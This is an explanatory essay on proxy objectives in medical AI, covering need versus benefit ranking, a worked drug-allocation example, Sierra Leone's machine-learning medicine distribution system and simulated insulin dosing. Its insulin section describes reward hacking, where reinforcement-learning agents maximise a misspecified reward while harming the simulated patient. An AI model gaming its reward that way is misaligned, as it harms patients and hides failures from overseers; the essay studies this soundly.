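# Proxy objectives in medical AI and who benefits when a system allocates drugs and treatment

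## How a stated health goal becomes a decision about who is treated

Hospitals, insurers, pharmacies and health ministries use software to help decide who gets a scarce drug, a donated organ or a nurse's time. Some of these systems are short formulas that a clerk could work out by hand, and others are models that learn from millions of records. In either case, somebody has to express the system's goal as a number that a computer can use. For example, "save lives" might be measured by deaths within a year, and "widen access to medicines" by units of medicine delivered. A number that stands in for a goal is called a proxy, and when there is too little treatment for everyone, the choice of proxy helps determine who goes without. Computer scientists study this problem as reward misspecification, while health economists and philosophers study many of the same questions as priority setting.

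### From the goal to the outcome

Suppose a health ministry wants to save lives with a limited stock of a drug. Saving lives is the *stated goal*. The ministry's analysts need an *objective*, the quantity that the software will maximise or minimise, which could be "deaths averted in the next twelve months". If nobody can measure what the ministry cares about, the analysts use a *proxy*, a measurable substitute. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, give the example of hospital readmission as a proxy for quality of care. They attribute such choices less to blunders than to how institutions keep records. Hospitals collect much of their data for billing, and developers use what is available.

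Many systems then use a model trained to predict an outcome, called the *target variable*, which may not be what its label suggests. In *Building Equitable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Zink, Morriss and colleagues (2023) discuss models that look for conditions such as diabetes in insurance claims. A patient counts as diabetic in such data only if she saw a doctor and the doctor entered the code, so the model predicts a recorded diagnosis rather than the disease itself. They also warn that a model can predict its target equally accurately for two groups and still steer care away from one of them if the target understates how ill that group is.

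An *allocation rule* turns predictions into decisions about who is treated. The usual rule is to treat everyone whose score is above a threshold, set so that there is just enough supply for the patients above it. A doctor then follows or overrides the recommendation, and the patient takes the drug or doesn't, before there is an *outcome*. Any step from prediction to outcome can fail while the others work. Liu and colleagues mention a sepsis alarm, common in American hospitals, that missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all inpatients, which is a failure of prediction. They also mention a pilot in which software recommended job programmes for unemployed people, but caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations. Neither failure was caused by the choice of objective, so a better objective would not have fixed them.

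### Need, risk and benefit

People who say that a drug should go to "those who need it most" may have any of three quantities in mind. *Need* is how ill a patient is. *Risk* is how likely a bad outcome is without treatment. *Benefit* is how much treatment would change that outcome. For a drug that prevents deaths, ranking by risk puts first the patients with the highest

P(death if untreated),

and ranking by benefit puts first those with the highest

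P(death if untreated) − P(death if treated).

If the drug cut everyone's risk by the same fraction, ranking patients by risk or by expected benefit would give the same order, so risk alone would be enough to set priorities. The two rankings differ when patients respond differently to treatment. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a comatose patient on a ventilator with a patient who has just started insulin. The first has very high predicted costs, but a care coordinator can do very little to help. The second has modest predicted costs, and a few phone calls might keep that patient out of hospital.

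Their study followed 9,266 adults in Washington State on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. One group of clinics kept ranking patients by risk. The other switched to ranking by predicted benefit, and its patients had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 member-months. That is a large effect, but there are reasons for caution. The clinics were not randomised, and several of the researchers work for Waymark, which delivered the service and earns its money from reduced hospital use. Both groups also contained only patients already in the top 30% by risk, so the study compared ranking by risk alone with ranking by benefit within a high-risk pool.

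*The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) reports a reanalysis of a large trial of intensive drug treatment to lower blood pressure. Treating people whose systolic pressure was 130 or more cut their cardiovascular risk by 1.65 percentage points on average, compared with 9.36 points from treating people for whom a model predicted some benefit.

Why would anyone still rank by risk? Partly because benefit is much harder to estimate: no patient both takes the drug and goes without it, so half of the subtraction is always missing. There is a moral reason too, which Liu and colleagues take seriously, namely that helping the worst-off first matches a common idea of who deserves help. *Indeterminacy and the principle of need* makes the underlying point about illness. A severely ill person and a fairly healthy one can have the same capacity to benefit, perhaps because medicine has little to offer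 the first, and most people would still say that the severely ill person's need is greater. (The paper would build "need" out of both illness and capacity to benefit, which is a wider use of the word than the one here.)

A system can measure need without using it directly to choose who is treated. *Learning Who Benefits Most* (Zaccagnino, Girolamo and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning tool for Italian local health services that has so far been tested only on synthetic and partly simulated data. The tool assigns each patient a need level, uses outside clinical rules to decide who is eligible, and then picks the set of patients and services with the largest total benefit that capacity allows. The need level can affect who is chosen only through eligibility and the benefit estimate.

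### Three ways of writing the wrong objective

*Misspecification* is a difference between the objective as written and the goal behind it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sorted such differences into three kinds, using simulations that included insulin dosing. In plain words, the kinds are wrong weights, wrong quantity and too narrow a scope. All three occur in drug treatment. Many of the examples come from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. That reward has to be explicit, so anyone can read it.

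An objective has wrong weights when it lists the right things but balances them badly. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) describes a reward for training a language model to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in simulation. Survival adds 15 points and death subtracts 15. Breaking a treatment guideline subtracts 10. At each step, a one-point worsening on an organ-failure score subtracts 0.125, and a rise in blood lactate subtracts up to 2. The penalty for breaking a guideline is therefore a third of the 30-point difference between survival and death. To keep training stable, the designers then divide the total by ten and limit it to between −2 and +2. Leaving the small terms aside, this limit halves the guideline penalty for patients who die, because their total would otherwise be −2.5.

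Medicine alone can't determine whether those ratios are right. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, call the weights in most such rewards ad hoc and cite evidence that small changes in them can profoundly alter the treatment a system learns. Leaving a drug's harm out of the reward gives that harm a weight of zero. When Xu and colleagues trained policies on hospital records, the usual hand-written rewards tended to produce higher doses than their own reward, which subtracts points for the size of the dose.

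Wrong quantity means that the objective measures something other than what matters. The best-known drug case, which involved no software, is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. It tested whether suppressing the frequent extra heartbeats that some patients have after a heart attack would prevent deaths. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 755 patients received encainide or flecainide and 743 received a placebo. The investigators stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months per patient, because the risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs. A system rewarded for reducing extra beats would have kept prescribing them.

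Xu and colleagues describe a similar but smaller problem: a reward of one point whenever mean blood pressure is between 70 and 80 favours any drug that moves the reading. The measured quantity can also depend directly on the treatment. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward for simulated sepsis patients on a smoothed version of SOFA, the standard organ-failure score, with a penalty for using vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. One component of SOFA is the vasopressor dose, so a change in the prescription changes the score before anything has changed in the patient's organs.

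An objective is too narrow in scope when it measures the right thing over too short a time, too small an area or too few people. In the standard rewards that Xu and colleagues use for comparison, survival means leaving intensive care alive, so a patient who dies at home on day 40 counts as a success. They defend this choice on the grounds that a system penalised for a death sixty days after discharge may learn that discharging patients is a mistake, even when the death had causes it could not affect. A wider scope therefore captures more of what matters but also adds noise. A hospital pharmacy whose objective covers only its own stockouts can reduce them by hoarding drugs that nearby clinics lack. The insurance claims that Zink and colleagues discuss cover too few people, since anyone who never reached a doctor is missing from the count of the sick.

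A misspecified objective does not always do damage. Pan and colleagues wrote nine such objectives, and for five of them, but not the other four, more capable systems produced worse results on the measure the researchers cared about. A gap between objective and goal is a reason to check the outcomes, which may be fine.

### Two districts and a hundred courses

In an invented example, a ministry has 100 courses of a drug. There are 100 patients in district A, which is richer, and 100 in district B, which is poorer. Without the drug, 10% of patients die in A and 20% in B. Completing the course halves a patient's risk of death, but an unfinished course has no effect. In A, 90% of patients complete the course, compared with 40% in B, where the clinic is far away and people lose a day's pay to reach it.

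One course averts 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.045 deaths in A and 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.040 in B. The ministry aims to maximise deaths averted, so every course goes to A.

| Use of the budget | Deaths in A | Deaths in B | Deaths averted | Gap between districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 courses to A | 5.5 | 20 | 4.5 | 14.5 |
| 50 courses to each | 7.75 | 18 | 4.25 | 10.25 |
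| 100 courses to B | 10 | 16 | 4.0 | 6 |
| 80 courses to B, with support | 10 | 15.2 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

A rule that ranked patients by risk would instead have sent everything to B, where the risk is double. The drug works equally well in both places, but distance and wages keep more patients in B from completing treatment, so the higher risk there does not mean a greater benefit.

The difference between the districts is 0.005 deaths per course, and one might expect so small an advantage to produce a slightly lopsided split. It produces 100 to nothing. If *a* courses go to A and the rest to B, the total averted is

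0.045*a* + 0.040(100 − *a*) = 4 + 0.005*a*,

which is a straight line. It rises with every course moved to A, however gentle the slope, so the maximum lies at the very end. The gap between the districts is also a straight line, 6 + 0.085*a*. Each course moved from B to A therefore widens the gap by seventeen times as much as it adds to the deaths averted, and since the gap appears nowhere in the objective, its size makes no difference to the answer.

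The result is fragile as well as extreme. If completion in B were 46% instead of 40%, a course there would avert 0.046 deaths and the whole stock would go to B. A six-point error in a survey of pill-taking would decide which district gets any courses. Real allocations are often less extreme, because the first courses in a district can go to the patients who gain most and later courses avert fewer deaths. Splitting the stock between districts can then be best.

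In some published models, the choice of objective determines which patients are treated. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) considers a diabetes programme with a few expensive glucose monitors to lend out each month. Maximising total improvement favours the patients who respond fastest, and a patient who would gain slightly less per monitor may never get one. In the paper's small numerical illustration, two units of budget give two groups scores of 1 and 12 when the total is maximised, and 3 and 8 when each group gets one unit. A healthcare example in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) treats all members of a patient group or none of them. With little weight on fairness, heart bypass patients get their surgery. As the weight increases, the money moves to dialysis patients, who are the worst off without treatment.

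Suppose the ministry takes an option the software was never given and spends a fifth of the budget, the price of 20 courses, on transport and follow-up calls in B, which raises completion there from 40% to 60%. A course in B now averts 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.060 deaths, and the remaining 80 courses avert 4.8. That beats the software's optimum of 4.5 on the ministry's own measure and also shrinks the gap to 5.2. The margin is small, since completion has to pass about 56% for the plan to do better, and in a real district nobody would know in advance how much the spending would raise completion. But the software had found only the best way to divide courses, which was all the ministry had asked it to do. Liu and colleagues make a related point about prediction tools in general, that adding resources may serve the final goal better than fine-tuning who gets the existing ones. Inoue argues for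 seeking different treatments for groups with high risk and low benefit, often people with low incomes or little schooling.

### A bad proxy, and a goal that is silent on distribution

In the two-district example, the number of deaths averted is measured correctly, and sending every course to A does avert the most deaths. Objecting to this result is therefore different from objecting to what happened in the heartbeat trial.

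In a *proxy failure*, the quantity being maximised diverges from the goal. Suppose the ministry's analysts had maximised completed courses, because pharmacies record those and data on deaths arrive slowly. They would have chosen A, with 90 completed courses to B's 40. They would have chosen A even if the untreated death rate in B were 30%, although a course in B would then avert 0.060 deaths, compared with 0.045 in A. That choice would fail by the ministry's own standard, and a better measure would save the lives lost.

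The other failure is *silence on distribution*, in which the system pursues the stated goal, but the goal doesn't account for how benefits are divided among people or groups. Better measurement wouldn't fix this, because even with perfect data on every patient in both districts, the system would still put A first.

The type of failure depends on the owners' stated goal. If the ministry had promised to widen access to medicines, or to reduce deaths in its poorest districts, "deaths averted" would leave out part of that promise, and allocating the same 100 courses to A would count as an ordinary misspecification.

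Some people make a strong case that leaving distribution out of a health goal is not an error. On their view, every death counts equally. Sending the drug to B instead of A saves half a life fewer per hundred courses, and a person who dies in A for the sake of a narrower gap has a fair complaint. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) describes the standard view among health economists, in which a clinician aims for the highest average health in a population of patients. That aim requires neither equal treatment nor equal results, and nobody can equalise both when groups respond differently to a treatment. For example, giving each of the two districts 50 courses is equal treatment, but it leaves the gap slightly wider than giving no drug at all.

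Equal distribution can also lead to more deaths. In the vaccine model of *Design of Targeted Community-Based Resource Allocation in the Presence of Vaccine Hesitancy* (2024), it led to 44,594 expected deaths, 694 more than the plan that minimised them. In another vaccine model, in *Including frameworks of public health ethics in computational modelling* (2025), one group received no vaccine under one of the ethical frameworks while doses were still available. An analyst who changes the objective to favour B without saying so also replaces the ministry's values with his own, though the decision belongs to the ministry.

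Several countries nonetheless consider more than the sum when they set priorities. Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands take severity of illness into account, and the UK body that judges which treatments are worth their cost has adopted a severity modifier. According to *Adaptation and illness severity*, Norway will spend more for the same benefit when the patient is more severely ill. *Needs assessment in long-term care* lists Norway's official principles as severity, benefit and resource use, which officials have to weigh against one another. Severity in this sense covers only health, as *The Ethical Basis of Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion in Healthcare* explains, so the higher risk of death among district B's patients would count, but the district's poverty would not.

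By that standard, a ministry that writes down only "deaths averted" has left out something it may well care about. Someone who favours maximising deaths averted can reply that weighing severity means choosing a number, and that in the two districts any weight above 1.125 on a death averted in B moves all 100 courses to B.

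## Allocating medicines to clinics in Sierra Leone

Every three months, Sierra Leone's National Medical Supplies Agency has to decide how to divide medicines among more than a thousand clinics and hospitals. Since 2010, the country's Free Health Care Initiative has promised free care and medicines to pregnant women and children under five. Foreign donors provide 70% to 80% of the supply, according to *Optimizing Health Supply Chains in LMICs with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Chung, 2024), and the quantities vary so much that their standard deviation is often as large as their mean. The paper also reports an estimate by agency officials that about 42% of what facilities requested went unfilled in the first quarter of 2022.

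Some of this shortage came from sending medicines to the wrong places. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Tonkolili district that quarter, 10% of the facilities that had run out before were still short, while 22% of the facilities with stock had more than they needed. The agency planned deliveries with an Excel tool that predicted each facility's demand from its average over the previous three months, which misses seasonal changes in demand from diseases such as malaria. When time was short, staff sometimes used the previous quarter's requests. Chung's team built a replacement with officials from the agency and the health ministry. The government tried it in five districts in 2023 and then adopted it nationwide.

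### From clinic records to a delivery list

The system uses monthly records of what each facility dispensed and a quarterly count of the central stock. Dispensing records understate demand during a stockout, because a facility that has run out of a medicine records zero however many patients ask for it. Bastani and colleagues warn that a forecast built on such records can underestimate what a facility needs because of its past shortages, and so keep it short. The team therefore trained its forecasts only on periods without a stockout.

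The forecasting system uses two random forests, which are models that average the predictions of many decision trees. One covers medicines and the other covers supplies such as gloves and syringes, and each is trained on data from all facilities. Separate models for each clinic would have had too little data, because there were at most 37 months of records for any one product and about 40% of the monthly data was missing on average. A shared model can learn from well-documented rural clinics that demand for antimalarials rises in the rainy season, and apply that pattern to clinics with too little data to show it.

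Poorer areas tend to have worse records, so a model trained on the records alone could leave them with too little medicine. To correct for this, the team made a second estimate of demand that relies much less on each clinic's own records. Satellite images of vegetation suggest where people live, travel times suggest which facility they would go to, and population and census data give the number of women and children. The team multiplied that number by the average use of a product per person to get the expected demand. They then added these estimates to the training data as artificial examples, which pull the forecast towards the population-based estimate where real data are scarce.

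Ordinary training also treats every forecasting error alike, although an error about a well-stocked clinic makes no difference to who gets medicine. Chung, Rostami and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains*, proposed a remedy while the system was still a prototype. They first train an ordinary model and run the allocation with its forecasts. They then retrain the model, giving more weight to facilities where errors would change unmet demand, mainly those that the first allocation left short. The weights come from a first-order approximation of how a forecasting error changes unmet demand. On one month of past data for eight medicines, unmet demand was 1.3% with this method and 15% with the Excel tool. The reweighting may account for only a small part of such gains. In a later test on historical data, Chung and colleagues found that adding reweighting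 to the system reduced unmet demand by 5%, while the whole system reduced it by 98% compared with the Excel tool.

The last step is the optimiser. For each product separately, it chooses the deliveries that minimise the expected total, over all facilities, of

max(demand − stock on hand − delivery, 0),

without exceeding the central stock. It draws many possible demands from the forecast and finds the deliveries that do best on average across them, which is a standard linear programme. District pharmacists receive the resulting list and can change it. In 2023 they mostly followed it, with an overlap between recommended and actual deliveries of 0.89 to 1, depending on the district.

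### Stockouts or unmet demand

Chung and colleagues rejected preventing stockouts as the objective, although it might seem the more natural choice, because a system could do very well on that measure by sending nothing to a few high-volume facilities and keeping all the others full. Suppose a hospital needs 500 units of a medicine, ten health posts need 50 each, and only 500 units are in stock. Sending all 500 to the health posts would leave just one of the eleven facilities out of stock, but the hospital would get nothing.

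| Split of 500 units | Hospital gets | Each post gets | Facilities that run out | Unmet demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the posts | 500 short, 0 delivered | 50 | 1 | 500 |
| Everything to the hospital | 500 | 0 | 10 | 500 |
| Half to each | 250 | 25 | 11 | 500 |

A system that minimised stockouts would send the hospital nothing, because a hospital that is one unit short counts the same as one that received nothing. Sharing the stock would get the worst score, since every facility would run out.

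The last column is the same in every row because facilities need 1,000 units and there are only 500. If every unit is used, 500 requests go unfilled, whichever facilities made them. In general, when demand is known and total need exceeds supply, unmet demand equals total need minus stock however the stock is split, unless a facility gets more than it can use. For example, sending 400 units to the hospital and 100 to a single post would leave 50 units unused and raise unmet demand to 550.

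Switching from stockouts to unmet demand therefore removes the reward for abandoning the hospital, but it adds no penalty for doing so. Many splits minimise unmet demand, including the one that minimises stockouts. The objective gives no basis for choosing among them, whereas in the two districts one split scored best.

How much this matters depends on how short the supply is. With 1,000 units in stock, the only way to reach zero unmet demand is to send the hospital 500 and each post 50, so the objective fully determines the allocation. Chung and colleagues report that central stock is often about equal to what the facilities lack in total. That is a good argument for their choice, because in such a quarter the main problem is that medicines go to the wrong places, which can be fixed without taking anything useful from anyone. But the supply isn't dependable. In the last quarter of 2023,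 donors sent so little that the government made no allocation.

### How uncertainty breaks the tie

In practice nobody knows next quarter's demand, and the uncertainty gives the optimiser a reason to prefer some splits to others. One more unit at a facility reduces expected unmet demand by the probability that somebody will need it:

P(demand > stock on hand + delivery).

If that probability is 0.9 at the hospital and 0.6 at a post, moving a unit from the post to the hospital reduces expected unmet demand by 0.3 units. At the optimum, the probability is the same at every facility that receives a delivery, and it is no higher at those that receive nothing.

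This rule equalises the chance that an extra unit will be used, which can differ a lot from a patient's chance of getting the medicine. Donahue and Kleinberg (2019), in *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand*, illustrate the difference with two villages and two generators. In a given week, storms cut power to two houses in village A with probability 0.4, and to three houses in village B with probability 0.7. Putting both generators in B serves 1.4 houses on average, compared with 1.1 for one generator in each village, so both go to B. A house without power then has a two-thirds chance of getting a generator if it is in B and no chance if it is in A.

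They also prove that the conflict disappears if every group's demand follows the same smooth distribution, stretched in proportion to its average. The allocation that maximises use then also gives everyone in need the same chance. In the hospital example, the hospital's demand would have to be ten times as variable as a post's, as well as ten times as large. The next table shows what happens to the 500 units under that assumption and two others, with bell-shaped demand and no starting stock.

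| Spread of demand around its average | Hospital gets | Each post gets |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the average | 250 (50% of average need) | 25 (50%) |
| Proportional to the square root of the average | 380 (76%) | 12 (24%) |
| The same number of units everywhere | 455 (91%) | 4.5 (9%) |

The bottom row uses a formula that Chung and colleagues derive for their training weights, which assumes for simplicity that the spread is the same at every facility. Each facility then gets its expected need minus an equal share of the total shortfall, here about 45 units. That is a small part of the hospital's expected need but nearly all of a post's. The middle row is roughly what one would expect if patients fell ill independently. The hospital's patients are equally sick in every row, and it does better in the lower rows only because its demand is more predictable for its size.

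The deployed system uses past records to estimate how much demand for each product varies at each facility. In a shortage, it would therefore tend to send less to a post with erratic demand than to an equally busy post with steady demand. Careless record-keeping could also make demand look erratic. When stock is plentiful, the system would tend to send more to the post with erratic demand, because that post needs a larger reserve.

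Other rules can limit these effects. Bastani and colleagues report that the agency sets a maximum delivery for each facility and a minimum based on the facility's request, size, type and surrounding population. The optimisation problem published in 2026 includes neither limit. Under the old procedure, officials also considered poverty when they set each district's share, but the published objective has no term for it. Poverty may still influence deliveries, but only if planners use their power to override the recommendations.

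### The 2023 rollout

The government chose 5 of the country's 16 districts at random to use the system for the second-quarter allocation of 2023. Nobody records the patients who leave without medicine, so the team measured consumption rather than unmet demand. If total demand is fixed and facilities don't waste medicine, each extra unit dispensed reduces unmet demand by one unit. The comparison covered 312 facilities in the five districts and 746 elsewhere, over five quarters. Because only five districts used the system, the team used synthetic difference-in-differences, a method that weights the control facilities and the earlier quarters so that the two groups follow similar trends before the rollout.

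Consumption of the allocated products was an estimated 19% higher than it would otherwise have been. On the standardised scale of the analysis, the coefficient is 0.116 with a standard error of 0.046. The paper reports p < 0.01 in its text but p < 0.05 in its results table. The table is right, because the coefficient and standard error imply a p-value of about 0.012.

Other methods gave similar estimates. A simpler comparison gave 21%, as did one restricted to facilities within 15 kilometres of a border between treated and untreated districts. Using products that the system didn't allocate as the control group gave 18%. The team found no signs that clinics ration when stock is low or hand out too much when it is high, though they had only monthly totals to work with. Either behaviour would complicate the link between consumption and unmet demand. If such behaviour had inflated the result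 by two percentage points in the treated facilities, the gain would still be 16%.

Missing data are a bigger worry. For several of the 36 products, more than 90% of the consumption records from before the rollout were missing. After the rollout, 68% of the records for ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic, were missing in control districts, compared with 22% in treated ones. Restricting the analysis to products without such an imbalance gave an estimate of 18%, which is reassuring. Another concern is that the government set the amounts for the control districts first, and the treated districts received what remained. Chung and colleagues present this as a way of keeping the two supplies independent, but if the remainder happened to be generous, consumption would have risen under any method of dividing it.

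Stockouts fell by 4.6%, which was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.12). A system designed to reduce unmet demand would not necessarily reduce them, as the hospital example shows. The evaluation did not measure health. Instead, the team estimated a cost of $5.24 per year of healthy life gained by combining the rise in consumption with World Health Organization figures for the value of treating each condition. The only running cost in that calculation is a server fee of $30 a month, so the system would be good value even if the health gain were a small fraction of the estimate. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, the government now owns the tool and uses it for more than 70 products.

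### Which facilities gained

The supplement to the 2026 paper breaks the 19% down by type of facility.

| Group | Share of facilities | Change in consumption | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and community health centres | 20% | +36% | Yes |
| Smaller health posts | 80% | +10% | No |
| Rural (over 0.25 miles from a town) | 92% | +19% | Yes |
| Urban | 8% | +24% | No |
| At least one stockout since 2020 | 77% | +32% | Yes |

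The larger facilities gained most, which suited the agency's officials, who wanted to give priority to places that reliably treat many patients. *Deploying Decision-Aware Machine Learning for Real-World Health Systems*, a first-person account of the project, describes the team's early debate over whether to favour rural clinics or protect larger facilities from running out of medicine. The team came to agree with the officials after field visits showed that small clinics were often unreliable or closed and that their patients travelled to larger ones in an emergency. During one visit, a small post stayed shut for two days in a row. A rule that sent equal shares everywhere would have sent some medicine to that post, where patients couldn't get it while the building was locked.

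Someone who prioritizes the smallest clinics could answer that people stop going to a clinic that never has medicine. If the agency then sends less medicine because few people come, the clinic has little chance to recover. Dropping the months with stockouts from the training data corrects for patients who asked for medicine and got none, but it doesn't correct for people who had already stopped coming.

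The difference between large and small facilities is also less certain than the figures of 36% and 10% suggest. The estimate for large facilities is barely statistically significant, with a coefficient of 0.368 and a standard error of 0.183. The coefficient for small facilities is 0.052, with a standard error of 0.037, so they may have gained something too. If both groups had gained equally, and the two estimates are independent, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

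Chung and colleagues base much of their case for equity on the 32% gain among "under-served" facilities. They count a facility as under-served if it ran out of anything even once between 2020 and the rollout, and more than three-quarters did. Penn Today describes the group as facilities with chronic stockouts that serve poorer and more remote populations, but a busy city hospital that ran out once would also qualify. The result shows that the gains reached ordinary facilities with occasional shortages, though it can't show that they reached the worst-off.

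The remaining quarter of facilities, which had never run out, may have dispensed less than they otherwise would have. Averaging the published estimates for large and small facilities, weighted by group size, gives almost exactly the overall effect of 0.116. For the same calculation to match the overall effect using the under-served group's estimate, the effect on the remaining quarter would have to be about −0.10. This is a crude calculation with a wide margin of error, and the mix of treated and control facilities may differ between groups. But moving a fixed stock around can leave some facilities worse off, and those that had never run out are a reasonable place to look for such losses.

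The rural result is the best evidence that poorer people benefited, because rural facilities in Sierra Leone tend to serve poorer populations. But nobody recorded the income of the patients who received the extra medicine, and a rural health centre can dispense more without reaching the poorest families nearby.

### Patients missing from the dispensing records

Dispensing records, like insurance claims, leave out sick people who never reach a clinic. Higgins, Jerome and colleagues (2023), in *Community and facility-level barriers to achieving UHC in Kono District, Sierra Leone*, surveyed households in 2019 and 2020 in Kono, later one of the five treated districts. About 90% of people said they sought care when ill, so the records there, at least, don't miss most of the sick. Cost was one barrier for the rest. The survey covered areas where the charity Partners In Health supports the clinics,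 and attendance may well be lower elsewhere. The same clinics scored only 32% for the availability of essential medicines, which supports the idea that supply was a serious obstacle.

People who stay away from clinics differ systematically from those who attend. *What are the trends in seeking health care for fever in children* found that the share of feverish children taken for care was more than 20 percentage points higher in 2019 than in 2008, but remained lower in the poorest fifth of households. In Bo district, *Integrated Determinants of Maternal Healthcare Decisions* found that rural women were less likely than urban women to see illness as a reason to seek care promptly, although complications of pregnancy and childbirth were common in both groups. Recorded demand would then understate need most in places where people are least likely to seek care.

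Even when a medicine is dispensed, the patient may have had to pay for it. *Free health care for under-fives, expectant and recent mothers* found that the 2010 policy made young children less likely to face charges but had no discernible effect on how much they used health services. When free medicines ran short, families often paid for stock meant for other patients. Estimates of how common such payments are vary widely. The review *Unsalaried health workers in Sierra Leone* cites one study in which about 20% of eligible patients were charged and another in which 96% of households said they had paid. A free tablet still counts as consumption if a clinic worker charges for it. Better allocation could reduce the payments that shortages cause, but it would do little about staff who charge because they have no salary.

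The population-based estimates offset part of this bias because they count the women and children who live near a clinic whether or not they visit it. On historical data, the system left 27% less unmet demand than a rule that allocated stock by population. But that comparison used recorded consumption as a proxy for true demand. A district where many sick people stayed at home would have appeared to need little, and the population rule would have scored worse for sending medicine there.

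## Simulated insulin dosing with health or cost as the reward

Researchers who study insulin dosing can test different objectives on the same patient because the patient is a computer model. They can train a system on one objective, record the doses it gives, and then start again with another. Nobody can rerun 2023 in Sierra Leone this way to find out which clinics would have gained under a different objective. Since 2022, insulin researchers have used two objectives, the patient's health and the cost of treatment, but they have not always treated the same one as the real goal.

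### A virtual patient and two rewards

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they must take it every day. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which damages the eyes and kidneys over years and can become an emergency within days. Too much makes blood sugar drop, and a severe drop can make a person lose consciousness. The simulator builds on a model of such patients that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. The virtual patient eats meals and wears a sensor that gives a slightly noisy reading every five minutes. After each reading, a program uses the past four hours of readings and doses to set the next dose.

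The program uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network as its *policy*, the rule that turns recent readings into a dose. After every dose, the simulator calculates a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make choices that lead to a higher total reward more likely. If some pattern of doses earns a high reward while harming the patient, training strengthens that pattern too. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and it can happen simply because the reward leaves something out.

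Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, print the two rewards that Pan and colleagues designed for this patient. Write *b* for the latest reading, in milligrams per decilitre, and *u* for the latest dose of insulin. The health reward is

−10 × [3.5506 × ((ln *b*)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]² − 10*u*,

and the cost reward is

−0.32*u* − 0.128 × (1 if *b* is below 70, otherwise 0).

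Both also subtract ten trillion points if the patient dies.

The squared part of the health reward is zero at a reading of about 139 and grows in both directions, so readings of 70 and 280 both lose 25 points. The last term subtracts 10 points per unit of insulin, so even the health reward penalizes using the drug. The cost reward charges $0.32 per unit. It also charges for ten emergency visits at $1,350 each for every year spent below 70, or about 13 cents per low reading. It charges nothing for high blood sugar unless the patient dies.

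### Lower risk at a higher price

In 2022, Pan and colleagues trained agents to reduce health risk and judged them by cost. They had in mind a patient with little money who might prefer the cheapest plan to the safest one, which would make health risk the wrong quantity to optimise for her. Larger neural networks reduced health risk more than smaller ones, but they also gave more insulin and their treatment cost the patient more.

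This is surprising given the prices. One emergency visit costs as much as 1,350 / 0.32, or about 4,200, units of insulin, which is more than three months' supply for someone who takes 40 units a day. An extra 10 units a day would pay for itself if it prevented one visit every fourteen months. The larger networks came out more expensive, so their extra insulin must have prevented fewer visits than that.

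The formulas may explain this result. Insulin lowers blood sugar, and the cost reward penalizes low blood sugar but not high. Extra insulin can therefore improve the health score by bringing down high readings, but it saves money only if better timing also prevents some of the lows. A patient on 40 units a day who spends an hour a day below 70 would pay about $4,700 a year for insulin and, by this formula, about $560 for emergency care. Once the larger networks were using more insulin, their costs were almost certain to be higher. The result may therefore reflect the difference between the two formulas more than anything about large networks.

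The simulation still illustrates a practical danger, because a clinic that recorded only blood sugar would have seen steady improvement as the networks grew and missed the rise in the patient's costs. Four of the nine misspecified rewards in the paper led to a sudden change in behaviour at some network size. In a traffic simulation, for example, larger networks stopped a car on the slip road so that the cars on the motorway could keep up their speed. In the glucose task, the patient's costs rose without any such jump, so the trend is easier to extrapolate if somebody tracks them.

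### The same patient with the roles reversed

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used the same simulator but made cost the proxy and health risk the true reward. One reason to use a simulator is that they trained each agent on about 50 million readings, equivalent to some 475 years of a patient's life.

The agent that optimised cost alone got a health score of −599,000, while an ordinary controller got −72,600. If these scores are plain totals over a twenty-day run of 5,760 readings, the agent lost about 104 points per reading. Under the published formula, a patient with no insulin and a constant blood sugar reading of about 590 would lose the same amount. A real person with type 1 diabetes would be dangerously ill long before the twenty days were over. The cost reward is also a poor measure of cost, because it leaves out what hospitals charge for treating dangerously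 high blood sugar.

Which agent counts as the failure depends on the goal the researchers chose before training. Pan and colleagues chose the goal of a patient worried about her bills, while Laidlaw and colleagues chose that of a patient worried about her blood sugar. Running the simulator can't establish which goal is right. An insurer that pays for both the insulin and the emergency visits could have written the same cost reward, so the formula can represent either a poor patient's interests or a company's.

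A sensible objective for an insulin program would probably include both health and cost, because people who struggle to pay for insulin sometimes use less than they need, and a plan that a patient can't afford won't keep her blood sugar under control. Somebody then has to decide how many dollars a one-point reduction in risk is worth. One could argue instead that the program is obviously for health and that the 2022 paper mislabelled its goal, and the result of optimising cost alone supports this view. If a clinic's stated goal were just low risk, the larger networks of 2022 would have served it well. The cost to poorer patients would then be something the goal left out, not a proxy failure.

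### When a proxy counts as hacked

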